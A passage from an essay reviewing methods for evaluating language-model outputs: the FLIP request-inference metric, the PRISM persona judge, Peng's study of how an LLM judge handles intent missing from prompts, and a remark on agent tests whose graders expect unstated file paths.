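| Qwen3-32B's rating of the similarity | 31.8% |
| Cosine of RoBERTa embeddings | 27.7% |
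| The guessing model's own rating | 21.0% |

They inspected examples by hand and suggest several reasons why word F1 did better than BERTScore. Requests are short, so each word matters more. Requests also often depend on a name or a place, and "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings but no words in common. Finally, many bad outputs answer a related but different request. In one example, the user wants a list of three causes of the French Revolution, and the guessed request is for an overview focused on the causes. The two requests are close in meaning, but as the paper words them, their word F1 is only 0.53.

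These are reasonable explanations for a small difference. Single runs of FLIP varied by about two points, though the researchers averaged over five runs. BERTScore was slightly ahead with one of the four guessing models, and it beat both BLEU and ROUGE-L. The results therefore favour one simple word count over BERTScore, but not word overlap in general.

A crude similarity score can be useful when it compares the right two texts. With FLIP, two very different outputs can both score high if they lead to the same guess, and nobody has to write a reference answer.

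A near miss can still win, however. Suppose a user asks, "How do I pause my subscription?"

| The output explains | Guessed request | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|
| how to pause | "How do I pause my subscription?" | 1 |
| how to pause | "How can I put my subscription on hold?" | 0.57 |
| how to cancel | "How do I cancel my subscription?" | 0.83 |

If the model guesses the right request but words it differently from the user, the instructions for cancelling score higher than the instructions for pausing. FLIP still has the weakness of word overlap, but now when comparing requests instead of outputs. This does less harm when the bad outputs are far off topic, as in the part of RewardBench 2 where FLIP did best.

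#### Inferring separate traits

In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) evaluate whether a chatbot stays in character, for example as someone very agreeable. Their method, PRISM, uses a model to judge an output rather than comparing the output with another text. The model judges how the output frames the task, how it treats the other person, and what its language is like. For each of these, the model assigns probabilities that the output fits the character, is unclear, or contradicts it. The score is the average probability of a fit.

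On a hard test with near misses, such as a reply written for a different personality in the same situation, PRISM with an open Qwen2.5 model picked the right reply in 68.2% of the groups, compared with 46.6% for GPT-5.4 as an ordinary judge. When Li and colleagues compared replies in pairs, the scores were much closer, at 80.9% for PRISM and 79.1% for GPT-5.4. The ordinary judge probably gave many replies the same rating, and the group test counts a tie as a failure, so PRISM's finer scale seems to account for much of its advantage. A finer scale is still useful to a developer who has to choose one reply. In the pairwise comparison, a small model also needed only three specific questions to perform about as well as a far more capable judge.

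### Intent that the prompt leaves out

*Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Peng, 2026) examines what happens when a prompt omits part of what the user wants. Peng wrote specifications for 30 tasks in travel planning, business analysis and technical documentation. Each specification had eight parts: what the user wants, why, for whom, when, where, by what method, how much, and with what effect on the reader. One travel task was to write a five-day guide to New York for tourists who wanted a flexible plan. The budget was 1,500–3,000 per person, and the guide had to be 3,000–4,000 words long.

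Every task had a complete prompt and seven shorter ones, each without one part. (The "what" always stayed in.) Six models answered the prompts in Chinese, and three of them also answered in English and Japanese:

$$30 \cdot 8 \cdot (6 + 3 + 3) = 2{,}880 \text{ outputs}$$

An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3, first gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5. It then compared the output with the complete specification and gave each part 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how well the content matched. A weighted average of these marks, with weights $w_i$ that depended on the task, gave a fidelity score:

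$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_i f_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_i = 1$$

Peng looked for outputs with full marks overall but a fidelity score below 0.8. These made up 25.7% of the 1,440 Chinese records and 58.6% of the 634 English records with complete scores. One technical document received 5 out of 5 although the intended audience was entirely missing. A business analysis received the same score without the methods named in the specification. The overall score hardly separated the outputs, since 84.7% of the Chinese ones received a 5.

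Two people then rated 60 of the outputs without seeing the judge's scores:

| Outputs | Number | Judge | Rater A | Rater B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks, fidelity below 0.8 | 25 | 5.00 | 3.04 | 3.20 | 3.12 |
| Full marks, fidelity at least 0.9 | 15 | 5.00 | 3.67 | 4.13 | 3.90 |
| Written from the complete prompt | 10 | 4.90 | 4.20 | 3.60 | 3.90 |
| Judge's score 3 or lower | 10 | 3.00 | 2.40 | 3.60 | 3.00 |

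The raters scored the 25 outputs with missing intent 1.88 points lower than the judge did. But they also scored outputs that had nearly everything 1.1 points lower than the judge did, so only about 0.8 points of the first gap can reflect the missing intent.

The two raters barely agreed on overall scores (0.006, where 0 is chance). Rater B preferred the outputs that the judge had marked down over the 25 that it had given full marks. The two raters agreed better on the separate parts, with a rank correlation of 0.478. This supports Peng's view that specific questions give steadier answers than a single overall score, which the tests with checklists also suggest.

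Peng also reports that the judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.695 for fidelity but only 0.251 overall. The comparison is somewhat misleading because the judge gave at least 40 of the 60 outputs an overall score of exactly 5, and so little variation limits how strongly the scores can correlate with people's.

Seven of the eight prompts for each task left something out, so a model often had no way of knowing what was missing. The judge may not have known either, because it gave the overall score first and received more information in later steps. In that case, full marks could be a fair score for how well the output answered its prompt. The 25.7% therefore doesn't measure how often models ignore what users tell them, or how often judges overlook it.

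The deletions don't explain all the missing intent, though. With equal weights, losing one part completely would lower the fidelity score only to 0.875, so most outputs below 0.8 must have missed more than one part or an especially important one. Peng sorted the results of the deletions into 795 cases where fidelity stayed high and 1,725 where it did not. In the first group it rose by an average of 0.118, and in the second it fell by 0.061. The average change over all cases was therefore

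$$\frac{795 \cdot 0.118 - 1725 \cdot 0.061}{2520} \approx -0.005$$

Deleting part of the prompt thus made almost no difference on average. Some outputs probably missed intent that the prompt did state, and some of the judge's marks may be unreliable. Separate rates for the complete and shortened prompts would help to tell these explanations apart, but Peng does not report them.

DeepSeek-V3 also wrote some of the outputs it judged. The paper discloses that Peng created the eight-part prompt format and co-founded a company that develops tools for writing structured prompts. The study is better evidence that a single overall score can hide missing details than of how often it does.

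How often models could make up for a deletion depended on what was missing. By Peng's criterion, they did so in 55% of cases when the prompt omitted the method, but in 16% when it omitted the audience. A model can guess that a guide to New York should cover Manhattan, because most such guides do, but it can't guess that the readers are wheelchair users.

Two managers may send the same request and leave the same records when only one of them wants deliveries to schools to continue. A rubric, a judge and backward inference must then each give the same output the same score for both managers. If the manager mentioned the schools in an earlier conversation, an evaluator can include that conversation in the judge's prompt or add a line to the rubric, but an evaluator can't add a wish that the manager never expressed.

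Evaluators sometimes fill such gaps without noticing. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes tests for agents in which the task omits a file path that the grader later expects. The result then depends on whether the agent happens to guess the path the evaluator assumed. An agent that asks where to save the file would serve a real user better, but it would fail a test that checks only the expected path.
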